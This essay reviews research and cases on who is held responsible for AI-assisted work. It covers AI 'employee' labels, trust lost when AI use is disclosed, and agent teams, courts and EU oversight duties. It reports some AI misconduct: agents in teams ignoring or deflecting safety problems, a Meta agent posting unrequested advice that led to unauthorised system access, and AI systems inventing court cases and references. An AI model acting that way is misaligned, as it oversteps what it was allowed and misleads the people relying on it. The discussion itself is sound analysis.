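| Overall review score | −0.4 (48) | −6.9 (44) |
| Share of errors caught | −0.4 (41) | −7.1 (37) |
| Asked for a second review when it could cost them | +2.6 (46) | +22.1 (50) |
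| Accountability assigned to themselves | −1.7 (59) | −9.3 (51) |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | +3.2 (14) | +8.4 (19) |

None of the differences among all managers is significant at the usual 5% level. The overall review score combines precision, the share of flagged passages that really were errors, with recall, the share of errors caught:

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

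Its fall of 6.9 points from 44 is the 16% decline that the paper's abstract reports. The 18% figure probably comes from the same subgroup, whose share of errors caught fell by 7.1 points from 37, or about 19%. Another version of the analysis could easily give 18%. The other two figures in BCG's summary, a nine-point drop in managers' own accountability and an eight-point rise in the AI's, match the subgroup and not the whole sample. BCG's research institute helped to run the study, so it is surprising that the summary omits this qualification. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a later version, from July 2026, which also found barely any effect for most managers and a 16% fall in error detection for the 23%.

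The subgroup result also needs some caution. If 23% of the 813 managers were in it, each version of the introduction had only about 60 of them. The difference between them and other managers is significant at the 5% level for review scores, but only at the 10% level for accountability. Wiles and colleagues also couldn't randomly choose which organisations put AI on their charts. They found that daily AI use, firm size and working in technology didn't explain the pattern, but something else about these organisations might.

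Krass and HCAMag both suggest that managers checked the human employee's work most carefully, but across the whole sample, review scores for Alex and the AI tool were practically identical. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that people given an AI employee worried 7% more about losing their jobs. The experiment in the March draft showed no such effect. The draft reports more worry among managers whose leaders already described AI as a teammate, but this is a correlation.

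### Were the managers passing the buck?

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that the requests for a second review meant people were "passing the buck". The paper's figures can be read more charitably. When asking carried no risk, almost everyone requested a second review, so the researchers added a stake. Managers who asked for one gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more.

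The average manager caught about 40%, so asking for another review was often the right choice. Wiles and colleagues recorded whether each request matched the manager's performance. In organisations with AI on their charts, the ALEX-3 label made well-judged choices about 17 percentage points more common. Those managers checked less well, but they seem to have known when they needed help. The extra reviews would still take up a colleague's time, and in a distributed team they might mean waiting another night.

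Shifting accountability to an AI is hard to excuse because an AI can't lose its job or pay damages. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between who managers feel is responsible and who can actually be held responsible. One manager they interviewed said, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

### People who blame themselves more

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, seem to have found the reverse. In four online studies, 1,801 people read about a team that processed bank loans, made up of either two people or a person and an AI. An audit then found that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants or lending them more than they could repay. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility between the two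 members on a scale of 0 to 100.

Participants assigned the person 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI than when the partner was human. In the fourth study, participants who imagined themselves in the team took 55.6 points of responsibility with an AI partner and 45.3 with a human one. Those who read about someone called Jo gave Jo 64.1 points with an AI partner and 55.1 with a human one. The effect was about as large for a harmless filing error as for falsified financial information.

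"More" doesn't always mean "most". In the first study, people with an AI partner took 47.8 points, which is still slightly less than half.

Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as less free to choose, and so hold its human partner responsible. Participants rated the AI as less autonomous, and in the second study these ratings statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect. But they gave the ratings after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given. The studies were not preregistered and used no real AI. They measured what people said they would feel about an imagined mistake, and people might be less generous when their own bonus depends on the answer.

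The observers' answers look a lot like a moral crumple zone. The observers held Jo more responsible when the partner was an AI, even though they knew nothing about how much control Jo had.

### Do the two results conflict?

The headline comparisons are different, as are the roles people had:

| | Wiles and colleagues | Nyilasy and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main comparison | AI employee or AI tool | AI partner or human partner |
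| The person's role | Supervisor of the AI employee, or user of the tool | Equal partner, or observer |
| What had gone wrong | Nothing yet; the documents contained errors to find | An audit had found the team at fault |
| Who could get responsibility | Oneself, one's team, the AI, leadership, others | The person or the partner |

These findings can both be true, because a manager could take more responsibility when working with an AI than with a human, but less when the AI is called an employee than when it is called a tool.

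The data from Wiles and colleagues allow a rough test, because some of their managers supervised a human, Alex, instead of the AI, ALEX-3. In organisations without AI on their charts, managers took 3.8 points more responsibility with ALEX-3 than with Alex. Nyilasy and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but this one could easily be due to chance. In organisations with AI on their charts, managers took about six points less with ALEX-3. The test is rough because a manager who thought Alex was responsible had to assign those points to "my team".

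Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect they found might reverse if people see the AI as having broad independent authority. A job title and a place on the organisation chart would presumably encourage this view. The results are therefore more consistent with each other than the headlines are, but nobody has compared a tool, an AI employee and a human partner using the same people, task and scale.

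This gives distributed teams some reason to be careful with names and job titles for a shared agent. A member in another country may know the agent only as a name in the chat, with a profile much like those of human colleagues she has never met. If she thinks of it as a colleague with its own duties, she may check less of what it posts.

### What it costs to admit using AI

Nobody can work out who did what if people hide their use of AI, and they have reason to hide it. In experiments published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026, Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues asked supervisors whether they would trust an employee's report. According to *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026), supervisors trusted 68% of employees who hadn't used AI and 24% of those who had. The use of AI, rather than the quality of the report, caused this difference.

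Tangermann writes that the loss of trust occurs even in workplaces that encourage AI. Avi Blizovsky (2026), on the Hebrew-language science site Hayadan, reports more precisely that trust fell even when the organisation permitted AI, but that the drop was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the organisation explicitly encouraged it. Some loss may remain even with encouragement, but the difference between permitting and encouraging AI seems to matter.

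Supervisors may have reasons for their distrust, since many have received unchecked AI-written work. But it isn't useful to distrust an employee who checked every line against the source as much as one who pasted in the AI's first answer.

Other experiments support this result. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, report 13 experiments in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, whether they were supervisors, subordinates, analysts or artists. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total, according to Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*. In Atlassian's experiment, people also judged open AI users to be lazier.

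Hiding AI use is risky too. In an article by the same researchers, AM 590 The Answer's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, they write that being exposed later seems to cost even more trust than disclosing. Someone who cares only about being trusted would then hide their AI use if

chance of being found out < trust lost by disclosing ÷ trust lost by being exposed

Suppose workers lose 10 points of trust if they disclose that they used AI, and 25 if they hide it and are found out. On average, they lose less trust by hiding it if the chance of being found out is below 40%. In an office, where a colleague may glance at the screen, that chance might be 50%, so people disclose. In a remote team it might be 20%, so people hide it. If the company openly encourages AI and disclosure then loses them only 4 points, the threshold drops to 16% and remote workers also do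 better to disclose.

These numbers are invented, and most people don't decide whether to be honest by weighing the odds. Remote colleagues may also find AI use easier to detect than in this example, because they read so much of each other's writing. But if distance does make AI use easier to hide, a remote team needs to keep the drawbacks of disclosure smaller than an office team does. USC Marshall School of Business' *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* describes research by Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers in which mistrust within the organisation also discouraged people from disclosing AI use.

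Bans probably make matters worse. Tangermann mentions the head of a recruiting company who banned AI-generated text in internal messages, and another chief executive who threatened to fire the next person to send unedited ChatGPT output. Both complaints are understandable, but employees who still use AI after such a threat have good reason to hide it.

A more useful note names the tool and describes how the work was checked, such as "drafted with Copilot; I compared the cancellation rule with the interviews". A supervisor can then judge the checking as well as the use of AI. Work done through a shared assistant may not need a note, because colleagues can see the request. None of the studies above tested either approach in a remote team.

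### Naming one person

AI agents can leave responsibility to each other too. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) examines why teams of agents sometimes act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member does less because others could act. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but giving agents a group chat or having them criticise each other's work didn't reliably help.

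Something similar happens when people share a monitoring task, but the remedy of naming a safety lead may not carry over to them. An agent given that role receives a new instruction and has no competing deadline, whereas a person has other work, may dislike challenging a friend, and can be asleep when the problem appears. However, people, unlike agents, can lose pay or standing if they neglect the job, which might make naming them more effective.

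Wiles gave HCAMag similar advice for human managers: "Every agent is owned by a person". That person answers for whatever the agent does wrong. The paper adds that organisations should set minimum standards for review, so that asking for a second opinion doesn't replace checking. This is a recommendation, and the experiment had no condition with a named owner.

An owner without control would be a new moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they could not prevent. Like a named checker, an owner needs time and authority, but they also need to see what the agent has read and done. A single owner would have struggled at Google, where some people couldn't tell whether the shared agent had registered an instruction.

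Many organisations don't fully monitor their AI agents. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a March 2026 survey in which 38% of organisations monitored their AI systems from prompt to final output, including the tools used along the way, and 17% monitored what agents sent each other. The paper also describes an incident at Meta that month, in which an AI agent posted unrequested advice on an internal forum and set off a chain of events that gave engineers access to systems they weren't authorised to see. No outside attacker was involved, and the paper concludes that the AI itself was the failure. That conclusion leaves out whoever allowed the agent to post without approval and anyone who acted on its advice.

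For smaller decisions, a distributed team could keep a one-line record: "Late cancellations go through reception. Decided by the product lead, drafted with a co-pilot, checked against the interviews by the researcher." Writing this record would have made the clinic team notice that it was making a decision and that nobody had checked it against the interviews.

### What courts have decided

Courts have so far had little sympathy for organisations that blame their AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot told a man he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and it refused to pay. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's advice. The tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It ordered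 the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI agent with a human name.

Organisations sometimes pay for errors in AI-assisted work without a ruling against them. In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The firm had used a GPT-4o system for some of the work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists the case under a headline that wrongly calls the refund a fine.

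Individuals can be liable too, especially professionals who sign their work. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court cases. He wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague who hadn't done the research signed the document without checking the citations. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm 5,000 dollars jointly, partly because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

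Liability between a company and its AI supplier is less settled. In a US lawsuit against Workday, job applicants allege that its screening software rejected people because of age, race or disability. According to *Governing at Machine Speed*, Workday argued that it only provided software, while employers assumed that Workday was handling compliance. In 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, without deciding whether the software discriminated.

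### The EU's oversight duties

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring that someone be able to intervene before anything goes wrong. It applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring and some ways of managing workers. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The article also mentions the risk of relying on them too much. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

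These duties do not apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), the new dates are December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

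Most of the work described here, such as drafting a specification or summarising a call, isn't high-risk under the Act. A shared agent could become high-risk if the company uses it to evaluate staff or to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour. An agent that reads every channel already has much of the information needed for both, so a small change in how managers use it could bring it under the stricter rules.

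In rough terms, Article 26 requires overseers to have the knowledge and authority to intervene, which people in a moral crumple zone lack. It doesn't specify how employers should arrange this across time zones. If the only trained overseer works in Lisbon and the agent acts outside her working hours, the company may need a second overseer in another time zone, or an agent that waits until she is back at work.
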